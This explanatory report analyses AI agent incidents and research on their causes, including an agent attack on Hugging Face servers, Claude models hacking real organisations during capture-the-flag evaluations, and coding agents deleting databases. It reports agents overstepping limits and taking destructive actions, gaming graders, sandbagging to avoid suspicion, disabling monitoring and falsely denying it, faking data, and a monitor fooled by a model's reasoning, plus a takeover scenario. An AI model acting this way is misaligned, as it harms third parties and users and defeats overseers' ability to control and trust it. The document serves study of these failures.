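The main experiment used four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. For each version, the researchers made 36 retrained copies and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Over the run, the gap between the grader and each other authority grew on average, in the grader's favour. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

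The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. An agent had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
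|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so its default behavior was much the same as when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished at any cost. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to reward-hack. For one coding preference, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This suggests that learning to cheat can make a model more reward-seeking in general, and that the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

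These results don't transfer directly to the agents in the incidents, because the o3 versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets. The evidence for an increase was also mixed on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, including the realistic agent exercises, which are closest to what coding agents do for customers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo 3 probably had far less of this training than o3, perhaps too little for the habit to form. But the result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

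Variety in training may partly explain the difference. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked it against several training set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

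If a developer spreads training evenly over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind can earn rewards in about 1% of the training. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will check, can earn them in all of it. *Physics of RL* finds that, in a toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at first. Developers commonly add variety to stop models from relying on narrow tricks, and doing so could also encourage reward-seeking.

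### Training as a choice

Someone who favours the negligence explanation can accept all of this evidence and still blame OpenAI for what it chose to reward.

There are signs that OpenAI could have done better. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge that reinforcement learning can introduce misalignment, but they also used it to reward traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, and reported improvements on most of their benchmarks. OpenAI now plans to use graders that penalise misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds for intervening during a run. It says that many of the methods it is now applying more broadly were in development well before the attack. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* goes further and traces a series of incidents to the company's training decisions, though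 part of its account is explicitly speculative.

In OpenAI's defence, a developer can't directly penalise reward-seeking when the model guesses correctly what the grader wants, because its answers look fine. But much of the cheating in these training runs was far more obvious. An agent that takes over a machine to change the time on a post leaves plenty of evidence, and OpenAI found such cases once it searched for them. Whether it should have searched earlier depends on how much effort the search required and what the company already knew.

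Even if OpenAI was careless in training, the model's tendency is still part of the explanation, because it is how the carelessness led to the attack. The tendency also matters in practice, because closing the hole in the sandbox would not remove it, and the model would still have it in its next task.

A bad reward is also a design fault in the ordinary sense, but not the one Newport means. A developer can change the grader and keep the agent loop, whereas Newport thinks the loop will cause trouble as long as a language model drives it.

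### From cheating to loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that in her personal view, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier. In a typical earlier case, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file. In the July attack, over a thousand agents worked on joint projects that outlasted individual members, and some gave up their own chances of success to help the others.

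Cotra imagines that after another jump of that size, agents could set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They could then draw in newer and more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed over more of its work, including the development of future models, the agents would gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems. In late August, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months, though she wasn't predicting a takeover by then. She also doubted there would be another warning as clear, since later agents might hide better.

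The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. She may be right about their abilities, but her scenario also requires agents to have a reason to stay hidden for months, and wanting a high test score doesn't obviously give them one.

An older argument does supply a reason. Almost whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will do better with more money, computing power and access, and worse if somebody switches it off or changes its goals. Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose that shutting down leads to one final outcome, while continuing to run keeps k others available. If someone assigns values to all the outcomes at random, the best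 one requires the agent to keep running with probability

k / (k + 1)

For k = 3 that is 75%, and for k = 99 it is 99%. Survival helps achieve most of these goals, even though it is not part of any of them. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind.

The calculation assumes that the agent plans well and that its goal is drawn at random, but developers don't choose goals at random. Long-term power is also no use for some short-term goals, and passing one test may be such a goal. A model can want a high score without having any plan for what happens after the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal that needs no extra instrumental reasoning.

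Training could therefore have taught the models to cheat without making them seek power. If cheating is all they learned, their misconduct should resemble what training rewarded, and better tasks and graders should reduce it. If they seek access more generally, they should do so even when they aren't being scored, and they should resist attempts to correct them. The July attack fits the narrower claim better. Agents gathered credentials and kept access, as instrumental convergence would predict, but they usually did so to get past a scorer. Simple score-seeking doesn't explain the agents that sacrificed their own chances, though. A trained habit of cooperation seems a more likely explanation for them than a shared ambition.

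Agents with a narrow motive can still do extensive damage. Hugging Face lost control of its servers to agents that were trying to pass a test. A model that deceives scorers may also deceive people. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

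Researchers have also tested whether learning to cheat leads a model to misbehave in other ways, with mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews several of these experiments. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers taught models about ways to cheat, then trained them in some of the company's real coding environments. The models later sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. Preventing the cheating helped, as did adding varied safety training and telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, so that it didn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. When AISI researchers tried to reproduce the work with open models in 2026, the models reliably learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct was less consistent.

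Two later cases are harder to attribute to a test score. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will try to escape oversight, but an agent that was only trying to finish its task might also weaken monitoring that got in its way. OpenAI would need to know what the agents were trying to achieve to decide between these explanations, and after the false denial it could not safely rely on the agents' own accounts.

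## Whether the models' recorded reasoning shows why they acted

Much of what outsiders know about the agents' motives comes from reasoning traces. If an agent recognised a boundary and crossed it anyway, its training looks like the main problem, but if it misread its situation, more of the blame goes to whoever misinformed it. Anthropic's incidents are the best cases for distinguishing these explanations, because the company's prompts contained a false statement and it later ran experiments to find out how much that statement had affected the agents' behaviour.

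### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

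All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. They also set no limits on where to look for the flag. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target. It came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, attacked it, downloaded user records and deleted an account. Four separate runs attacked this company. In all of them the model's reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, and none stopped because of it.
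- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a login that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It had written earlier that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down. It ran tests to see whether the internet was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into a stranger's system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.
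- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness meant that the command for doing so didn't work, and seven later attempts failed too. It got into somebody else's machine and continued until its budget ran out.

Only the unreleased model stopped because it had recognised a real target.

### How Anthropic's account changed

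On 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models in its prompts that there was no internet, so they had, "arguably reasonably", taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped. But it said Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour, since the model had even looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address.

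A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blamed a security failure and two alignment issues: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. In the full assessment, which followed on 9 September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

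Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment, so the September account adds a cause without withdrawing the earlier one. The office of US Representative Casar had complained in a letter that Mythos 5 reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way past it, and that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without sharing the results.

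### What traces can and can't show

Researchers had known for years that a reasoning trace can misstate what drives an answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which the prompt suggested a wrong answer or reordered the multiple-choice options. This changed the models' answers, but their stated reasoning didn't mention it. Models trained to reason at length still have this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a finding that they mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found them more faithful than models without such training, although one of the main comparisons used only one type of hint on one exam-style benchmark.

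Other experiments cut the trace short, insert a mistake into it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to do its task. They can also be "performative", when the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

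Some parts of a trace are probably more reliable than others. A hacking exercise that lasts many hours takes a lot of reasoning, so the traces are probably a good guide to how the agents carried it out. But a model can publish a package without first justifying it, so the justification in its trace may have had little to do with why it did so.

### Changing the stated reason

*Position* (2026) describes testing whether a trace shows why a model acted by changing the factor that appears decisive in the trace and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the trace implies. In several experiments that fit this description, Anthropic's researchers replayed a transcript up to a chosen point, edited what the model had seen or written, and tallied what it did next.

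| Model | Reason in its trace | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Added stronger signs that it was real | Acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, the same as without the change |
| Mythos 5 | The internet is simulated | Added a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
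| Opus 4.7 | The real company is part of the exercise | Added a record showing a business several years old | Engaged with the company's system in 67% of replays, against 69% without the change |
| Opus 4.7 | The real company is part of the exercise | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | The real company is part of the exercise | Added a note in the user's turn forbidding access | 0% |
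| Unreleased model | The internet is a replica | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of replays, against 5.5% without the change |

Opus 4.7's stated reason fits its behavior fairly well. The model had already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of that didn't change what it did, but signs that it lacked permission did. After the notice, most of its remaining activity was reading, such as browsing public pages.

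But the model's reasoning raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had. The model looks careless, and a sentence in the prompt about which systems were in scope would probably have stopped it. This supports the developer negligence explanation, and Anthropic had acknowledged in July that such a sentence might have prevented the incidents.

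Mythos 5's stated reason, that the internet was simulated, explains its actions much less well. With the stronger signs, the model acknowledged in its trace that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, yet it went ahead as often as before. Its stated belief therefore can't have had much effect on its decision. It did have some effect, because the plain statement stopped the upload, although in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated route instead. Mythos 5 seems to have been willing to continue on very little evidence that the target was simulated, unless it was nearly certain that the target was real.

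The unreleased model's behaviour followed its stated belief closely, but this result needs care. Putting words into a trace is not the same as changing the evidence, since a model tends to continue in line with what it has already written. With the original evidence and no added words, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every stretch of ten actions had carried the same independent chance of stopping, an even chance would have taken

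ln 0.5 / ln (1 − 0.055) ≈ 12

stretches, or roughly 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances were independent. If they weren't, some runs might never have stopped. Either way, the good behaviour that had encouraged the company in July was partly luck.

### Misinformed or biased

The models may still have simply been misled. To test this, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged about 1% to be real. For the unreleased model, the figures were 66% and 31% while it was investigating whether the system was real.

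These comparisons probably overstate the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies the question directly, while the original model often didn't address it. The fresh copies also hadn't seen the prompt, which contained the false statement that there was no internet access, and a model could reasonably give that statement some weight.

But the prompt shouldn't have outweighed all the other evidence. Suppose it justified odds of 99 to 1 that the internet was simulated, and that each new sign was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent signs would then have made the real internet more likely, since 2^7 = 128. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, but they weren't independent, because a good enough replica would produce all of them. The model relied on this reasoning, which can be made to fit any evidence. When security companies' scanners installed its package,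 for example, it described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged the possibility about 88% of the time shortly after committing to publish the package, but only around 15% of the time by action 250 of about 1,880, and the rate was close to zero when the package went live. The false statement had been in the prompt from the start, so it can't explain why the model's answers got worse even as the evidence became clearer. The rate rose to about 40% after the harness compacted the history for the second time, which suggests that the model's own earlier text had been sustaining its confidence.

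Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described a question as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise). If its answers simply reported what it believed, they shouldn't depend on who will read them. But the model denied any harm most of the time even in private, and offering privacy may hint that there is something to confess. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

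When the model did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to "1 to 2% or less" when the researchers challenged it. This seems reckless, because a model can have good reason to stop without being sure that it is harming strangers, and a 5% chance would be enough for most people.

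Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. Mythos 5's trace described the environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### Momentum and training

If Mythos 5's stated belief didn't drive its actions, Anthropic suspects that momentum did. Its researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read before acting, it stopped 90% of the time. With one of the model's own turns in between, it stopped 55% of the time, and with three, 40%.

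This fits the design explanation fairly well. The most plausible continuation of a transcript full of attack steps is another attack step, and the agent loop keeps adding them. But some models are more likely to continue than others. When the researchers gave other models the same transcript at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay, compared with about 23% of replays for Mythos 5.

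Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training. Mild versions of the biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more common as it went on, unlike in OpenAI's runs. Two of Anthropic's findings still suggest that training played a part. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may learn to assume that it is in one, and some models had treated being in a simulation as a reason why reckless behaviour was acceptable.

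Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. It released the version trained without those tasks, partly because staff found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, training with a wider set of such tasks cut the average score for biased reasoning from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point, scored 4.1.

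Newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the exercise, which the researchers built so that the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. They counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. The test software is designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model had also written that at least part of the situation was fake, and this time it was right. Anthropic reports that the two newer models reached that conclusion less often and were less likely to do harm when they did.

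### Agents that knew the rule

The Hugging Face attack is a clearer case of agents recognising a boundary and crossing it. Anthropic's prompts had set no limits, but ExploitGym's rules did, and many of OpenAI's agents acknowledged those rules. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had decided the attack was part of its task. One noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents' false belief about the scorer concerned how to pass, not what they were allowed to do.

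The agents' admissions are probably better evidence than Mythos 5's excuses, because writing that it is breaking the rules doesn't help a model finish its task. The agents also worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but, as Wijk and colleagues point out, did not try to alter their recorded reasoning. They seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't look there, which removes one motive for making that reasoning misleading. Still, none of this shows that "peers doing it" was why that agent acted.

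In another test, in July, AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that they took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5, which in one run invented online identities and pressed a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more struck that agents kept choosing unauthorised routes when these looked useful. His reading better fits some runs in which the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Neither the request to hack nor an impossible task fully explains what they did.

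Biased reasoning can also mislead the software meant to catch it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. With the reasoning removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half.

### Science fiction and aims

Another reason Newport discounts traces is that he thinks the model justifies its output after the fact with familiar themes. He cites research finding that a model is more likely to write stories of AI running amok when the prompt mentions that it is an AI, and less likely when science fiction is removed from its training texts. He says that presenting hand-picked passages as evidence of malice "borders on research malpractice".

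Some of the traces do read like science fiction. One from Anthropic's unreleased model includes speculation that its whole evaluation might be running in a sealed, future-dated replica of the world. Newport's idea of justification after the fact is close to Anthropic's conclusion about Mythos 5.

But if his argument is right, a trace can't prove an honest mistake any more than it can prove malice, and Anthropic's July account depended on the mistake being honest. The themes also don't explain what the models did. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company, the early Opus 4.6 never mentioned a simulation, and both attacked outsiders anyway. Four models gave different reasons for doing much the same thing, so the common cause is probably the open connection, the missing limits and a strong tendency to keep working on the task.

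One of Newport's readers replied that it is still useful to attribute aims to agents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, in which we predict what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Taking this stance doesn't require believing that a trace is accurate or that the system is conscious. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) is similarly careful, separating the evidence that an agent acted from the evidence about why, and using words such as "believed" only to report what a trace contains.

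Attributing an aim to a model is useful if the aim predicts what the model will do when circumstances change. If Anthropic's unreleased model aimed to bring its task to some acceptable end, and not to break into things, it should take a permitted way out. The researchers tested this by telling it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. When replayed from a later point, where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The aim correctly predicts that the model would tend to accept the offer, but the model was less likely to quit once it had a theory that let it continue.

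It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 was hiding doubts from its operators. If it was, its actions as well as its answers should change with its audience. Anthropic's published experiments varied the audience only when testing its answers.

The reader's own prediction about Hugging Face was that the agents wouldn't have done many of the things they did if they hadn't "believed" that a scorer would check how they got their answers. Someone could test this by telling agents in a simulated copy of the exercise that only the flag counts. If the agents' aim was to pass, most should submit the flag they had calculated and stop. If they had drifted, or if breaking in had become an aim of its own, many should carry on. Outsiders can't use the internal research model, but they could try the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol.

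## Deleted databases and other incidents in everyday use

Most of the evidence so far comes from hacking tests. In everyday use, an agent is fixing a bug or tidying an inbox for a user, and usually nobody is scoring it. An explanation that fits the tests may therefore fit everyday incidents badly.

### What agents do wrong at work

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues offers a way to check, because it covers both settings. Of its 253 incidents, 199 were eligible for closer study. For these, the team could verify what happened, an action that the agent chose had caused the harm, and reproducing it wouldn't require training a model. Researchers had demonstrated 89 of the 199 as attacks on commercial products, 28 came from companies' evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attackers' campaigns. That leaves the 72 that did real-world harm, 62 of them without an attacker. Each incident has one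 root cause in the catalogue:

| Root cause | What the agent did | Incidents with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | Took a drastic step that a person would have needed approval for | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox to reach its goal | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user or owner | 7 |
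| All others | | 11 |

The label "goal overreach" best describes the behaviour in the hacking tests. It applies to 27 of the 199 eligible incidents, and 21 of those 27 took place in companies' evaluations. It applies to only one of the 67 incidents with coding agents, while 21 of the 67 involve a wrong target. Ten of the overreach cases did real-world harm, and at least four of those ten must have started in evaluations, because only six of the 27 happened elsewhere.

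This contrast comes partly from the definition, because an agent that isn't in a sandbox can't escape from one. But the contrast still suggests that agents in everyday use mostly cause harm by mistaking what they are acting on, or by taking a drastic step that nobody made them check.

There are exceptions. The agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was doing routine data collection. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that disguised a secret access key to get it past security controls and published it online while trying to obtain another team's work.

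### Labels and missing rates

Language models did most of the cataloguing, searching the web for reports and checking them against sources such as company post-mortems. Models from two companies then labelled every incident, and a third settled their disagreements over 134 of them. One of the researchers read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the root cause each time. But when a model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without access to the earlier labels, it assigned the same root cause to only 55. The small gap between the two leading causes is therefore weak evidence that one is more common than the other.

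The figure of 21 probably understates how often agents had too much access, because labellers use "unchecked authority" only if nothing else applies. If several causes fit, they choose the one closest to the agent's decision. An agent that deletes the wrong database with a key it should never have had would therefore count as a wrong-target case.

None of these figures shows how often agents go wrong, because the size of a catalogue depends on three things:

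reported incidents = tasks attempted × harms per task × share of harms reported

Eligible incidents without an attacker rose about sixfold, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. If people gave agents three times as many tasks and were twice as likely to report a failure, that would explain the whole increase even if agents were no more dangerous than before. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 incidents and Microsoft's in 11, but Wang and colleagues think these counts reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. Anthropic's total also includes incidents from its own evaluations.

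Catalogues also differ in what they include. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, according to Mawson, while the Agent Incident Registry has 487 records. Individual entries can be wrong. OECD's AI-written entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although the user recovered the data.

### Replit's code freeze

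In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing it to an agent. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. Fortune (2025) reported that it deleted the live database anyway, along with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he was able to restore it with the rollback feature.

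Lemkin's freeze was only text in a conversation. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he concluded that users of such services cannot enforce a freeze, and reported that the agent broke his again seconds after he posted this. The agent also did its development work on the same database that the live site used, and Wang and colleagues' rebuild of the incident supports this as a cause.

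Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Lemkin could have been more sceptical. He had already caught the agent inventing data and reports, and The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback, including for database changes. But Replit called itself "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the product to people who couldn't program and could hardly have known to check for a shared database.

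The invented data are the part of this case that looks most like the hacking tests. Lemkin complained that the agent kept covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and a grader that checks only whether a program seems to work would reward that. It is harder to imagine a grader that would reward deleting the user's database, so a trained habit of cheating doesn't explain the deletion, which was the worst thing the agent did.

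### PocketOS's stray token

In April 2026, Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's data using an access token for Railway, the company's cloud provider. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also delete storage volumes. He blames Railway for giving every token full permissions.

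Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but its website didn't make clear which to choose, and the easiest path produced a token with access to the whole account. As Abdelwahab describes them, even the narrower options didn't limit which operations a token could perform within its workspace or project, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's data.

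Railway also gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but it deleted the volume at once when a program sent the request directly to its systems, as the agent did. The company now applies the 48-hour delay to both kinds of request, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) names this incident as the reason.

The loss was temporary. On the Saturday after the deletion, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings, and Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup. The deletion seemed to have erased the newer backups too, but Railway kept separate copies elsewhere and had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware.

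Crane published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. As the agent quoted it, the rule against destructive commands covered only "git commands". Deleting a storage volume isn't a command in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so the agent violated the rule's intent more clearly than its wording. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If so, it was mistaken about its target, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while acknowledging that this was outside their task. But the confession is weaker evidence than a reasoning trace, because the agent wrote it after the event in answer to an angry customer's question.

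Cursor had advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from destroying a live system, but they didn't stop this deletion. According to Crane, a Cursor employee had already acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands when a user had told it not to run anything.

### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon disputes that its best-known case was an AI incident. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reported that engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require.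 One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It called AI's involvement a coincidence. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers had asked about it.

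The newspaper had also reported an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon told its reporter that "both instances" were user error, then publicly denied that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if the earlier outage affected another part of Amazon.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. Gizmodo answered that a person didn't, and an agent did. The permissions explain why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why the agent thought it was a good idea. To show that AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and people cause outages. If agents make a share a of all changes to live systems and cause a share b of the outages, their risk per change, relative to people's, is

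[b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

If, for example, agents made 20% of the changes and caused half of the outages, a change made by an agent would be four times as likely to cause an outage as one made by a person. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public reply includes no figures of this kind.

In March 2026 a briefing note for a meeting of engineers in Amazon's retail business described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also listed new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established" as a cause. Fortune reports that the reference to AI's role was deleted from the note before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the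 incidents had involved AI, and that AI hadn't caused it.

### Dividing the fault

In all three cases, several parties could have prevented or greatly reduced the harm. The table gives one change for each that would probably have been enough.

| | Replit | PocketOS | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ask before touching the database | Ask before deleting the volume | Choose a smaller repair |
| Harness | Block changes during a freeze | Require approval for deletions | Require approval whatever the engineer's permissions |
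| Deployer | Keep real data off a product on trial | Keep the token where the agent couldn't read it | Give the engineer a narrower role |
| Infrastructure provider | Separate development and live databases | Delay every deletion | Make the deletion quick to undo |

A party that could have prevented harm isn't necessarily at fault for it. Brinsa divides responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers set the agent's standing instructions and decide when it must ask for confirmation, deployers grant it access, and users make the immediate request. He warns that "developer" is too vague a term for deciding liability, because a model's maker, an app company and a business customer can each do part of the development.

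This works fairly well for PocketOS. The company left a token within the agent's reach, but it had little reason to know what the token could do. Cursor was responsible for the guardrails it had advertised, which failed. Railway, which has no layer of its own in Brinsa's scheme, decided how much the token could do and whether deletions were permanent. It would also have helped if the model had been less willing to guess, but Anthropic couldn't have known which of a customer's volumes mattered.

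In the Replit and Amazon incidents, responsibility is divided among fewer parties. Replit built the agent's harness and also provided the database. Amazon made Kiro, set the permissions, ran the service, and wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week. "User error" is an odd description when the user is an employee working under those conditions. Amazon's remedy was to change company procedure by requiring peer review for access to live systems.

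*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), by de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, assigns fault to developers by a general rule instead of case by case. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents from 2013 to 2025, involving all kinds of AI, and analysed 214 that happened at work. They asked workers and AI developers how a system should behave in particular tasks, using twelve pairs of opposites such as imaginative or practical. A language model then read news reports of each incident and judged whether the system had shown a trait that workers didn't want, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait.

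By this test, 179 of the 214 incidents (84%) came from a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted. Lawyers, for example, wanted a practical research tool and got an imaginative one that made up court cases. Under the paper's rule, developers are responsible for a mismatch if the surveyed developers preferred the trait that workers rejected. Otherwise, the mismatch is put down to other causes. The paper reports that developers may be responsible for 74% of the mismatched tasks, although its counts (293 of 378) give 78%.

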